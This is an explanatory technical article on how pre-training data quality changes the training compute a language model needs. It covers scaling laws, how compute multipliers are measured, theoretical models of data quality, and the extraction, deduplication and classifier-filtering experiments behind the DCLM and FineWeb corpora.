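# How the quality of pre-training data changes the compute a language model needs

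## What a compute saving from data means and how it is measured

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Most of its ability comes from pre-training, a very expensive first stage in which the network repeatedly predicts the next token in a huge body of text. A token is usually a word or part of a word. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the network's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. Later stages turn the result into an assistant or an agent. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes those later methods in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as mostly harnessing an intelligence that pre-training has already produced.

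A developer who wants a better model can use more compute in pre-training or use better text, and each can partly substitute for the other. If a cleaner corpus brings a model to a given level of ability with less compute, the developer can stop there and save the rest, or keep training and get a better model with the same total compute. Measuring the saving takes some care because the usual measure of training progress stops working when the training text changes.

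### From web pages to a corpus

The main source of raw text is Common Crawl, a foundation that downloads part of the public web about once a month and gives the result away. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Common Crawl, 2026) lists 2.14 billion pages from two weeks of crawling, or 360 tebibytes of uncompressed content. Only 0.7 billion of the addresses were new, so successive archives overlap heavily. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) pooled everything Common Crawl had collected before 2023 into a set of 200 billion documents, about 240 trillion tokens. They trained their final model on 2.6 trillion tokens, roughly one percent of that. Raw text is plentiful at this scale, and developers have to choose which part to use and in what form.

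Five operations turn the crawl into the training corpus. Extraction pulls the readable text out of a page's HTML. Deduplication removes identical or nearly identical documents. Filtering removes documents that fail some test. The test may be a simple rule against spam or a quality classifier, which is a small model that scores documents so that only the highest-scoring ones are kept. Mixing sets how much text each source contributes, such as how much computer code to include alongside ordinary web pages. Rephrasing uses a language model to rewrite existing documents in another style.

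### Training compute and the Chinchilla law

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) that go into training. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* counts the operations for the final version of a system. For a dense model, one in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, a simple approximation works well:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* explains the factor of 6. Each parameter requires two operations per token when the network predicts, and four more when the training program works backwards from the error to calculate how to change the parameters. One standard setting in *DataComp-LM* has 6.9 billion parameters and 138 billion tokens, so C is 6 × 6.9 billion × 138 billion, or 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOPs. Li and colleagues estimate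 that this takes about 3,700 hours on a single H100, a common data-center chip.

The formula covers only the compute used in the final training run. It excludes small trial runs and the compute used to prepare the text, for example by running a classifier over billions of documents or rewriting them with a language model.

How far does a given amount of compute get a model? Researchers answer with a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss or score from its size, its tokens or its compute. Loss is the average prediction error: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that came next. The best-known law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted

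$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because some of the text is unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by the network's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited training text. *Exploring Graph Representations of Logical Forms for Language Modeling* (2025) gives the fitted constants as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a model with 7 billion parameters and 140 billion training tokens, the three terms are 1.69, 0.18 and 0.31, which gives a loss of 2.18. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) still fits the same five constants and uses 6ND.

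With compute C fixed, a larger parameter count N requires a smaller number of training tokens D, and the compute-optimal split between them is the one with the lowest loss. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and tokens should grow in about equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher scored 60.0%.

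Most of that 7.6-point gain presumably came from the better split of compute between parameters and tokens. Both models drew on the same text collection, in slightly different proportions, and the optimizer and tokenizer changed only a little. A new corpus can therefore look far better than it is if the baseline model's compute was badly split. The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is approximate. One of the three fitting methods that Hoffmann and colleagues used gave 40 billion parameters as the best size for Gopher's compute budget, and they saw signs that their power laws overestimate the best size at large budgets.

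Most deployed models don't follow the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters, because the developer also pays every time somebody uses the model. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) notes that counting this cost moves the optimum towards smaller models and more tokens. A model trained on more than the compute-optimal number of tokens for its size is usually called overtrained. The fitted law shows why developers overtrain so readily. If the compute for the 7-billion-parameter model above is increased tenfold, the predicted loss falls to about 2.04 whether all of the increase goes into tokens or half of it (on a logarithmic scale) goes into a bigger model. At a hundred times the compute, however, the even split reaches 1.94, and the 7-billion-parameter model would need roughly 280 times its original tokens to match that.

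### Why a corpus can't be judged by its own loss

Lower loss indicates a better model only within one corpus, because E depends on the text. A corpus of weather bulletins and shipping notices would be very easy to predict, so a network trained on it would reach a very low loss while learning almost nothing else. Filtering causes a milder form of the same problem, because it changes both the text the network learns from and the text on which the loss is calculated. For this reason, *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) rejects training loss as a way to compare datasets.

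One solution is to measure every model on the same held-out text. The models may split that text into tokens differently, so loss per token still isn't comparable, and researchers use bits per byte instead, where lower is better. Suppose a model gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight, on (geometric) average, which is a loss of 3 bits per token. If its tokens average four bytes, it scores 0.75 bits per byte. Another model whose tokens average two bytes might have a loss of only 1.5 bits per token, but it is no better, because it also scores 0.75 bits per byte.

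Pachocki proposes loss as a common yardstick for comparing developers' models, and OpenAI has published a series of such measurements. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), the series covers 13 base models, all scored on one held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. Using the same text for every model removes the problem of easy corpora, but a test made of code favors models trained on a lot of code. A training corpus may also include the test text, which is known as leakage. Hoffmann and colleagues found that Chinchilla beat Gopher in bits per byte on every part of The Pile, a public collection of text, but they put more weight on other tests because Chinchilla was trained on four times as much data and so had more chances to have seen the test material.

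The alternative is to compare benchmark accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right. This is closer to what people want from a model, and most studies of training data rely on it, but it is a coarser measure. MMLU questions have four options, so a model that has learned nothing useful scores 25%. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* reports that about 7 billion parameters and 140 billion tokens is the smallest scale at which most corpora lift a model above chance. Benchmark questions can also leak into training data. *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025) reports that 14.1% of MMLU, and 32.0% of the mathematics test Math-500, can be found in commonly used open pre-training datasets.

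Some researchers combine the two measures. They calculate bits per byte on the correct answers to benchmark questions, which improves smoothly even in models too small to pick the right option. They then fit an S-shaped curve that predicts accuracy from bits per byte. They have to fit this curve separately for each corpus, because two models with equal bits per byte on the correct answers can differ in accuracy if they learned from different text.

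### Reading a compute multiplier off two curves

To measure a compute saving, researchers train models on a baseline corpus and an improved one at several compute budgets, then plot score against compute, with compute on a logarithmic axis. Both curves rise, and the improved corpus has the higher one. The vertical gap between them is the gain in points at equal compute. The horizontal gap gives the compute multiplier, which is how many times as much training compute the baseline corpus needs to reach the same score. A multiplier of 2 means that the improved corpus needs half the compute.

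The term "compute multiplier" spread from industry. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei (2025), who heads the AI company Anthropic, illustrates it with an imaginary coding test on which a $1 million model solves 20% of tasks and a $10 million model solves 40%. With a 2x multiplier, a model that solves 40% would cost $5 million. Amodei writes that frontier companies regularly find multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes about 2, and very occasionally about 10. Betker (2023), in *Compute Multipliers*, estimates that even a 5% improvement saves a company with 4,000 GPUs, at $25,000 each, about $5 million.

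Many studies report only the vertical gap, usually at a single budget. Converting it into a multiplier requires the slope of the baseline curve. Say a benchmark score rises by 5 points for every tenfold increase in compute, and the new corpus adds 2 points at equal compute. The baseline would need 2/5 of a tenfold increase to catch up, which is 10^0.4, or about 2.5 times the compute. In general, with a gain of g points and a slope of s points per tenfold increase,

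$$\text{multiplier} = 10^{\,g/s}$$

The slope matters as much as the gain:

| Gain at equal compute | 3 points per tenfold | 5 points per tenfold | 10 points per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 2.2x | 1.6x | 1.3x |
| 2 points | 4.6x | 2.5x | 1.6x |
| 4 points | 21.5x | 6.3x | 2.5x |

So the same 2-point gain is equivalent to 4.6 times the compute on a benchmark that responds slowly to scale and 1.6 times on one that responds quickly. A large multiplier may therefore be due more to a flat benchmark than to a good corpus. A flatter benchmark also magnifies any error in the measured gain. At a slope of 5, a 2-point gain that is uncertain by half a point gives a multiplier between 2.0 and 3.2. A 1.2x multiplier at that slope amounts to only 0.4 points, which could easily be ordinary variation between two training runs.

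The calculation also assumes that the slope is constant over the range being compared. Accuracy curves flatten near chance and near the top, and there the formula turns trivial gains into huge multipliers. Fitting whole curves is safer. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* tests a way of ranking documents by their similarity to benchmark questions. It trains 53 models per corpus at budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs. It then divides the fitted accuracy curves into bins, takes the ratio of compute on the baseline corpus to compute on the improved corpus in each bin that both curves reach, and averages the ratios.

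Other studies use simpler methods. *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* fits a curve to its baseline models alone, then uses it to estimate how much compute they would have needed to match each improved model. *TasteVal* (2026), which applies the measure to AI systems doing research, compares how much compute two runs took to reach the weaker run's final score. If the baseline took 40 GPU-hours and the other run took 20, the multiplier is 2. Any further improvement in the better run doesn't affect the multiplier.

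Betker reserves the term for improvements that hold at every model scale. For such an improvement, the two curves are parallel on the logarithmic axis and a single number fully describes the gap. A change of corpus may not meet this condition. If the curves converge or cross, an average over the measured range is a poor guide to the saving in a run a hundred times larger. The measured saving also depends on the training regime. A compute-optimal baseline can match the lower loss by increasing both network size and token count, while a fixed-size baseline can only be trained on more tokens. The two measurements can differ widely when the gap is large, as in the Chinchilla arithmetic above (280 times against 100).

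A multiplier also depends on the benchmark and the baseline. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) reports results for a method that picks documents with the help of a small existing language model. The method's average multiplier ranges from 1.27 to 2.42, depending on which rival method it is compared with, and its multiplier reaches 3.7 on the single benchmark XStoryCloze when the baseline is randomly chosen text.

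### What "quality" means

Measuring a compute saving doesn't require a theory of good writing, and such a theory probably wouldn't help much. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* questions whether anyone could rank a mathematical proof, a poem and a news article without knowing what the model is for. Li and colleagues found that people's judgments of quality are of only limited value for picking out good training text.

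The working definition of quality is therefore relative to a set of tests. One corpus has higher quality than another if the same network, with the same training program and compute, scores higher on those tests after training on the first corpus than after training on the second. Under this definition, a badly written forum thread can count as higher-quality text than a fine novel. The ranking of two corpora may also change with the tests, so developers can select text that suits their benchmarks better than it suits anything else.

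## Why better data should need less compute, in theory

The simplest theory assumes that one token of the better corpus improves a network as much as q baseline tokens, regardless of the network's size or how far training has gone. Training on D tokens of the better corpus is then equivalent to training on D' = qD baseline tokens, where D' is the number of effective tokens. The loss on a fixed test text is therefore L(N, qD), where N is the network's size and L is the baseline's scaling law with all its constants unchanged.

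### From a token multiplier to a compute multiplier

A developer with the better corpus has a budget of 6ND = C. Multiplying both sides by q gives

$$6ND' = qC$$

This is the same constraint faced by a developer who trains on the baseline corpus with q times the compute. Both developers choose N and D' to minimize the same function under the same constraint, so they reach the same loss. The compute multiplier is therefore q at every budget. The argument does not depend on the particular formula for L. The multiplier is also q for a model of fixed size, because the baseline run needs q times the tokens at the same N.

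With the Chinchilla constants, q = 2 would lower the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model after 140 billion tokens from 2.18 to 2.13. Reaching 2.13 on the baseline corpus would take the same model twice the compute. For a fixed compute budget, better text also makes the compute-optimal model larger by a factor of q^(β/(α+β)), which is 1.37 for q = 2, and reduces the number of actual tokens by the same factor. A developer who doubles the quality of the text should therefore nearly halve the ratio of tokens to parameters.

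The result fails if quality changes anything other than the token count. Suppose the better text also makes loss fall faster with tokens, so that β is 0.30 instead of 0.28, and both corpora give the same loss at D₀ tokens. At a fixed model size, the multiplier after D tokens of the better text is (D/D₀)^(0.30/0.28 − 1), which is 1.4 at a hundred times D₀ and 1.9 at ten thousand times. If the better text's β is lower instead, the saving shrinks with scale, and a corpus that gives lower loss in every small run can give higher loss in a large one. Whether real corpora differ in their exponents has to be measured.

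Changing the floor E has larger effects. Even on a fixed test text, the floor can depend on the training data. For example, no amount of English would teach a network to predict Hungarian well. Suppose the better corpus lowers E by 0.05 and changes nothing else. For compute-optimal runs, the multiplier is about 2 near the budget of the 7-billion-parameter model, 4.6 at a hundred times that budget, and about 35 at ten thousand times. Beyond roughly three million times that budget, the better corpus reaches losses that the baseline can't reach with any amount of compute.

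### Putting quality into the scaling law

Can anyone calculate q from the text itself? Chang, Paltenghi and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Parameter-Constrained Language Models with Quality Data*, proposed estimating it from two properties of the text:

$$q = e^{\,aV + bS}$$

Here V is the diversity of the text, S is its syntheticity, and a and b are fitted constants. Multiplying the token count D by q gives the number of effective tokens. Diversity is the size of the text after compression with gzip, divided by its original size, so repetitive text scores low. Syntheticity is the geometric mean of the probabilities that an existing chat model, Llama-2 7B, assigns to the tokens. Text that resembles a model's own output scores high.

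The researchers trained over 200 models with 25 million to 1.5 billion parameters on three kinds of text: random web pages, pages selected to resemble the evaluation tasks, and machine-written paraphrases. They then fitted the constants to average accuracy on eight tests of commonsense reasoning. Predicted and actual accuracy correlate at 0.83, though this was measured on the same runs used to fit the constants.

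The fitted a is −12.8, so the formula gives less diverse text a higher q. Text that compresses to 35% of its size would get 1.9 times the q of text that compresses to 40%, and a single sentence repeated forever would get an even higher q. The formula clearly can't hold for texts very different from those used to fit it. Across those texts, syntheticity also tended to fall as diversity rose, which makes their effects hard to separate.

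A bigger obstacle to reading this q as a compute multiplier is that every run lasted 100,000 steps, whatever the size of the corpus. The models made about 48 full passes (epochs) over the smallest corpora and about 9.5 over the largest. D in this law therefore counts distinct tokens, not processed ones. A high q means that a developer can get the same result from less distinct text, which helps if text is scarce but does not reduce 6ND.

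Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, started from the other end and damaged clean text by known amounts. Their law puts a quality parameter Q, between 0 and 1, into the token term:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta} Q^{\gamma}} + E$$

In the experiments, Q is the share of documents left intact. Each language-modeling run used web text in which between 0 and 50% of the documents had half their tokens replaced with random ones. A small eight-layer network was trained for one pass over 100 million, 1 billion or 10 billion tokens. With seven noise levels, three dataset sizes and three repeats, there were 63 runs. Another 63 runs tested translation from English to German, with tokens blanked out instead of replaced.

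The fit gave β = 0.396 and γ = 0.401 for language modeling, and β = 0.250 and γ = 0.173 for translation. Because both values of γ are well below 1, Subramanyam and colleagues conclude that the effective amount of data falls more slowly than quality does. That comparison leaves out β. The token term is the same as B/(D·Q^(γ/β))^β, so the exchange rate is

$$q = Q^{\,\gamma/\beta}$$

For language modeling, the exponent γ/β is 1.01, so a corpus with half its documents damaged is worth almost exactly half its tokens, and an intact corpus has a compute multiplier of 2 over it. Although each damaged document kept half of its original words, on balance the network learned almost nothing from it. Damage did less harm in translation, where the exponent is 0.69 and a half-damaged corpus is worth 62% of its tokens. When the language models predicted text from outside their training source, the exponent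 was 0.86 and the half-damaged corpus was worth 55% of its tokens.

These runs support the exchange rate in one respect. As the number of tokens grew a hundredfold, the extra loss from noise shrank at close to the predicted rate. If noise had raised the floor E, part of that extra loss would have remained. But each task used only one model size, so the fit combines A/N^α with E, and the runs can't show whether noise harms a larger model less. The paper's claim that cleaner data allows a smaller model comes from the assumed formula. Random tokens are also an unusual kind of bad text, and presumably much easier to recognize than spam in fluent English.

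### Pruning and the limits of a constant multiplier

Under the exchange rate, the saving is always q. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) analyzes a case in which the saving keeps growing. It uses the perceptron, a very simple neural network that sorts points into two classes by drawing a flat boundary between them. A "teacher" perceptron labels random points, and a "student" has to recover the teacher's boundary from the labeled points. If the points are a random sample, the student's error falls only in inverse proportion to their number, because once the student's boundary is roughly right, most new points lie far from it and the student already classifies them correctly.

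Suppose a developer ranks the points by their distance from the boundary before training. The hard points lie close to it, and each of them narrows the remaining uncertainty about where it runs. If the developer always keeps the same fraction of the pool, say the hardest 20%, the error first falls exponentially but then returns to the old power law. The lasting gain is at most a constant factor, as with the exchange rate. To preserve the fast decline, the developer must keep a smaller fraction as the pool grows. Each retained point then adds about as much information as the one before it, and the error falls at least exponentially with the number of points used in training. The theory leaves out the resources needed to collect and rank the growing pool.

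When data is scarce, it is better to keep the easy points instead, because they establish the general direction of the boundary. Hard points determine its exact position but carry little information about its general direction, and a student that has only a few of them overfits.

The ranking has to be accurate. In practice it comes from a probe, a student trained briefly on the full pool. If the probe's boundary is off by 10 degrees, keeping less than 24% of a very large pool brings no further improvement, and at 20 degrees the limit rises to 46%.

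Sorscher and colleagues tested the theory on image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, they found the same switch from easy to hard examples as the pool grew. On three image collections, stricter pruning of larger pools beat the power law over the range they tested. On the largest, ImageNet, even with the best rankings, they could discard only about 20% of the images without losing accuracy, perhaps because the collection was already curated. None of these experiments involved language models. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023), however, argues that methods that score each example can't beat the power law when they keep 30% of the data or less.

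Later theory narrows the conditions further. Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, studied linear classifiers whose training labels may be wrong. Keeping the hard examples gave the lowest error only when data was abundant and the labels were accurate. With little data or poor labels, training on everything was better. Dohmatob (2026), in *Hard Way, The Only Way*, showed that in an extreme version of the favorable case, it is best to train a linear classifier with N parameters on only the 2N hardest of a far larger number P of examples. The error is then proportional to N/P, compared with √(N/P) when training on all the data with squared error. That slower rate is typical of loss functions like squared error, but the loss that language models minimize has a different shape, so they may have less to gain.

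The idea is hard to apply to text. A hard example in these theories has a correct label and lies near a boundary, but the hardest web text to predict includes random strings and serial numbers, from which there is nothing to learn. Choosing predictable text doesn't solve the problem either. *How to Train Data-Efficient LLMs* (Sachdeva, Coleman and colleagues, 2026) found that this lets through repetitive nonsense and rejects informative pages on niche topics. In the paper's tests, choosing documents that another language model rated as informative beat training on the full corpus, while choosing documents to cover as many topics as possible often only matched it.

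### Junk text and stored knowledge

Besides wasting training time, bad text may take up room in the network, as though the network had fewer parameters. If it reduced the effective number of parameters by a constant factor, the algebra of the exchange rate would apply again, with N in place of D, and removing the bad text would save a constant factor of compute. The saving in larger networks therefore depends on whether bad text reduces their effective number of parameters by the same factor.

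Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much information networks store from biographies of imaginary people. Each biography gave randomly chosen details, such as a birth date, university and employer. They used each trained network's accuracy to calculate how many bits of this information it had stored. Networks trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter, while those trained on each fact 100 times stored about 1 bit.

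They then added junk. Only one token in eight came from the useful biographies. The rest came from biographies of 100 million other people, most of whom never appeared even once. Training ran eight times as long, so each useful fact still got its 100 exposures. If junk merely wasted time, this would have made up for it completely. Instead, storage of the useful facts fell by a factor of up to 20. The table compares storage with that of networks that had 100 exposures and no junk:

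| Exposures per useful fact | Training tokens | Storage with junk | Storage with junk, useful text labeled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8x | 20x lower | 2x lower |
| 300 | 24x | 3x lower | equal |
| 600 | 48x | 1.5x lower | not tested |
| 1,000 | 80x | 1.3x lower | not tested |

The networks trained with junk had not caught up even with 80 times the tokens. The compute multiplier from removing this junk was therefore more than 80 for storing facts. It would have been 8 if the junk had only diluted the useful data. This is by far the largest saving in any of these theories, but it applies only to this one ability.

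The label in the last column is a special token at the start of every useful biography. Allen-Zhu and Li compare it to putting a domain name such as wikipedia.org in front of each page. Nothing in the training program marked the token as a sign of quality, but adding it removed most of the damage. Much of the harm therefore seems to come from the difficulty of telling useful biographies from junk. Junk biographies that repeatedly described the same 1,000 people did no harm, presumably because a network can memorize so few people with a tiny part of its capacity.

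Junk lowers the number of useful facts stored per parameter, and more exposures or a label reduced this loss, so a larger network would still store fewer useful facts than its size allows. The loss would be greatest for facts that appear rarely. But this prediction assumes that the junk has exactly the same form as the useful text and contains nothing learnable. The networks tested were also small, with at most about half a billion parameters in the main 100-exposure tests.

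### When a larger network can separate good from bad

*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) gives a reason why model size might matter after all. A network with limited capacity minimizes its total loss by using that capacity where it reduces loss most. If knowledge-dense text makes up a small share of the corpus, a small network reaches its lowest total loss by learning none of it. Once the network's size or the share of such text passes a threshold, learning that text reduces total loss more than using the capacity elsewhere, and the network abruptly begins to learn it. If loss on ordinary web text follows a power law in model size, the threshold share does too.

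Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, describe a model in which the interference disappears completely. They offer it as an after-the-fact explanation of experiments in which large networks, after long training, did better on unfiltered web text than on filtered versions. The network here is a single matrix that turns an input vector into an output vector. Its rank r, the number of independent directions it can handle, stands in for model size. The corpus is a mixture of k tasks, each of which needs one direction, and the inputs of different tasks are orthogonal, so the input alone reveals the task. The lowest loss that the network can reach, above the unavoidable noise, is

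$$\sum_{j=r+1}^{\rho} \sigma_j^2$$

Together, the tasks need ρ directions, and the σ's are the strengths of these directions in descending order. A direction is stronger if its task is common in the corpus. The network learns only the r strongest directions.

For example, a dataset might contain three equally strong tasks with unrelated outputs. If junk makes up 80% of the data, one useful task 15% and another 5%, the values of σ² are in the ratio 0.80 : 0.15 : 0.05. A rank-1 network learns only the junk, a rank-2 network also learns the more common useful task, and a rank-3 network learns all three. Once a filter has removed the junk, a rank-2 network can learn both useful tasks. Filtering therefore helps the smaller networks as much as adding one rank would, but it doesn't help a rank-3 network, which already learns both useful tasks.

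So this model predicts that large networks lose nothing by absorbing bad text, while small networks need it filtered out. The prediction depends largely on the assumption that inputs are orthogonal, which guarantees that a network can distinguish junk from useful text. The assumption therefore serves the same purpose as Allen-Zhu and Li's label. A web page that looks reliable but isn't would violate it.

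The formula also describes the best possible fit to unlimited data, so it leaves out training time. In a finite training run on a corpus that is 80% junk, four-fifths of the tokens processed are junk. If the network learns nothing useful from them, removing them gives a compute multiplier of 5, provided that enough clean text remains. This holds even for a larger network with enough rank to avoid the interference, because the same share of its training tokens would be junk.

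Making a network larger doesn't correct for false statements in its training data either. If enough documents name Copenhagen as the capital of France, a network of any size will learn the wrong capital. For false documents, Mohri and colleagues derive a separate condition, which is that a filter helps if it keeps a smaller share of the relevant documents that are wrong than of those that are right. A very strict filter can fail this test by discarding nearly all of the documents that contain the right answer. Mohri and colleagues also searched Common Crawl for documents relevant to MMLU questions in four subjects and had a language model classify them. In every subject, documents that supported the correct answer outnumbered those that contradicted it by at least twelve to one, so filtering out falsehoods could improve a model only slightly on questions like these.

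## Experiments that change only the corpus

Researchers can't derive from theory how much compute better data saves, so they have to measure it. The most direct way is to train the same network twice, with the same optimizer and number of tokens but different text, and compare the scores. Apart from chance variation between runs, any difference comes from the corpus.

Such comparisons were scarce until 2024. As Li and colleagues pointed out, researchers usually compared corpora using models that also differed in architecture, compute or training settings. Their testbed, DataComp-LM (DCLM), removes those differences. To test a corpus, a researcher picks one of five scales, selects text from a pool, trains a standard model with a fixed procedure and runs 53 tests on it. The smallest scale trains a model with 412 million parameters on 8.2 billion tokens, which takes 26 hours on one H100 chip.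 The largest trains a model with 6.9 billion parameters on 276 billion tokens, which takes 7,300 H100 hours. The main score, CORE, averages 22 tests that give fairly steady results even for small models, on a scale where 0 is equivalent to guessing and 100 is a perfect score. Researchers still used DCLM's best corpus as a baseline in late 2026.

A result from this design strictly applies only to one training recipe at one scale. Li and colleagues tested other recipes and found that the benefit of a better corpus was largely independent of the training settings. They also compared ten ways of building a corpus at three scales. Scores at 6.9 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.89 with scores at 412 million and 0.92 with scores at 1.4 billion, so researchers can usually pick the right corpus from small runs. The multiplier may still change with scale, because the saving could halve between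 the small runs and the large one without changing the order of the corpora.

Each pool also contains about 57 times as many tokens as are used in training, so a filter can discard 98% of the text before any of it has to be repeated. Developers who train on many trillions of tokens don't have this much spare text.

Chance variation is harder to judge. Li and colleagues ran 416 experiments but acknowledge that they couldn't properly examine the variation between repeated runs. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of design with a 1.71-billion-parameter network. To account for this variation, they trained two networks on each version of their corpus, with different random samples of the text and different starting parameters, and averaged the scores. They trained over 70 models, using about 80,000 H100 hours.

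### Getting the text out of a page

Common Crawl offers ready-made text alongside the raw HTML, and many early corpora used it, although it retains a lot of menus and boilerplate. Li and colleagues trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on 28.8 billion tokens and got a CORE score of 20.7 with the ready-made text, 24.1 with text extracted by the program resiliparse and 24.5 with text extracted by trafilatura. They chose resiliparse because it runs eight times faster than trafilatura. Replacing the ready-made text therefore raised the score by at least 3.4 points, more than their best quality classifier later added at the same scale.

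Extraction can do damage that an average over 22 tests doesn't fully show. According to *AICC* (2025), rule-based extraction programs often strip out mathematical formulas, remove the indentation from computer code and flatten tables into a string of words. Later filters cannot restore a table destroyed this way. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) found that extraction changed scores by up to 10 points on WikiTQ, which asks questions about tables, and 3 points on the programming test HumanEval.

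### Rules and duplicates

After extraction, Li and colleagues applied the rules of an earlier corpus called RefinedWeb. These rules remove pages that aren't in English, come from blocked addresses, have an unsuitable length or repeat themselves too much. Deduplication and a quality classifier then reduced the pool further:

| Stage | Share of original documents left |
|---|---|
| Extracted pool | 100% |
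| After rules | 19.9% |
| After deduplication | 13.7% |
| After quality classifier | 1.4% |

Filtering shrinks the pool from 240 trillion tokens to 3.8 trillion, 1.6% of its original size, and produces a corpus called DCLM-Baseline. A single step removes half of all documents, and that step is almost certainly the removal of non-English text.

Finding near-duplicates among billions of documents would take far too long if a program had to compare every pair. A technique called MinHash avoids this. In Penedo and colleagues' version, the program breaks each document into all its sequences of five consecutive words. A hash function gives every sequence a pseudo-random number, and the program records only the lowest number in each document. The chance that two documents share the same lowest number equals s, the number of sequences they have in common divided by the number of distinct sequences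 in the two together. The program repeats this with 112 hash functions, divided into 14 groups of 8, and treats two documents as duplicates if all 8 numbers match in any group. The probability of that is

$$1-(1-s^{8})^{14}$$

which comes to 5% for documents with half their sequences in common, 77% at three-quarters and over 99.9% at nine-tenths. Li and colleagues compared MinHash with a Bloom filter, a compact record of text already seen, and the resulting models differed by at most 0.2 CORE points.

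How widely to search for duplicates matters more than the method. Penedo and colleagues started with 36 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. When they deduplicated all the snapshots against each other, starting with the newest, only 4 trillion tokens remained, and models trained on them were hardly better than models trained without any deduplication. The process had removed 90% of one snapshot from 2013. They then trained one model on what was left of that snapshot and another on the removed text, which they first deduplicated by itself. The model trained on the removed text was better. The text that was left contained more advertisements and lists of keywords.

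Deduplicating each snapshot separately left 20 trillion tokens and produced clearly better models than deduplicating across all snapshots. The reason seems to be that good pages often stay online for years and turn up in many snapshots. Global deduplication reduces each of them to one copy, but junk pages that appeared only once also keep their one copy, so the proportion of junk rises. Separate deduplication kept the copies from different snapshots, and this repetition acted as a crude quality filter.

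Global deduplication is still in use, however. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes a pipeline that deduplicates 152 open datasets against each other, removing 2.13 trillion of their 25.25 trillion tokens. The pipeline then sets how often to sample each group of documents, based partly on quality, which can restore the extra weight that good text lost in deduplication.

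Penedo and colleagues used their failed experiment to find new filtering rules. They calculated more than 50 statistics on the good and bad versions of the 2013 snapshot and looked for the ones that differed most. This gave 16 possible rules, and they kept three after trial runs. The rules discard a document if at most 12% of its lines end in punctuation, if at least 10% of its characters are in duplicated lines, or if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. Together they removed about 22% of the tokens in the test snapshot and raised the average score by about 1%. Filtering the full corpus with these rules and several older ones left 15 trillion tokens, which they released as FineWeb.

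### Classifiers trained on examples

Rules can detect a badly formatted page, but they can't tell whether a well-formatted page is worth reading. For that, Li and colleagues tried seven filters on top of the rules, at 1.4 billion parameters and 28.8 billion tokens:

| Filter | CORE |
|---|---|
| Rules and deduplication only | 27.5 |
| Pages that other pages are likely to link to | 26.1 |
| Removing documents with similar meanings | 27.1 |
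| Linear classifier on text embeddings | 27.2 |
| Asking a language model whether the document is helpful | 28.6 |
| Text that a small language model finds easy to predict | 29.0 |
| Text where the right word is often among a small model's top guesses | 29.2 |
| fastText classifier | 30.2 |

The best-performing classifier, fastText, is also the simplest. It learns a list of numbers for each word and each pair of neighboring words, averages these lists over a document, and uses the average to calculate how likely the document is to be good. Li and colleagues trained it on about 400,000 documents, half of them good examples and half random pages from RefinedWeb, which served as the bad examples.

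The choice of good examples made more difference than the choice of filter. With 6.9 billion parameters and 138 billion tokens, using Wikipedia as the good examples gave a CORE score of 35.7, and using pages linked from Reddit gave 34.7. RefinedWeb scored 36.9 at this scale without any classifier, so selecting pages that resemble an encyclopedia probably lowered the score. The best examples, which brought the score to 41.0, were instructions with their answers from a dataset called OpenHermes 2.5 and high-scoring posts from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Keeping the top 10% of documents also worked better than keeping 15% (39.8) or 20% (38.7).

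Explanatory answers to questions resemble many of the tests in form, so the classifier may simply be finding test questions. Li and colleagues removed every passage that appeared to match an MMLU question and trained again. The score rose from 51.8 to 52.7, so leaked questions don't explain the gain. A preference for text that resembles the tests in style or subject could still explain part of it.

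When a mixture of Wikipedia, books, code and scientific papers made up a third of the corpus, scores rose for all three weaker web corpora but fell by 1.6 points for an early version of the filtered corpus DCLM-Baseline.

### Classifiers trained on a language model's grades

A developer can also describe good text and have a large language model find examples of it. Grading every page this way would cost far too much, so Penedo and colleagues had Llama-3-70B-Instruct grade only 460,000 FineWeb pages for educational value, from 0 to 5. They told the model to add up points criterion by criterion and to focus on knowledge taught in primary and middle school, because it otherwise tended to favor very technical pages.

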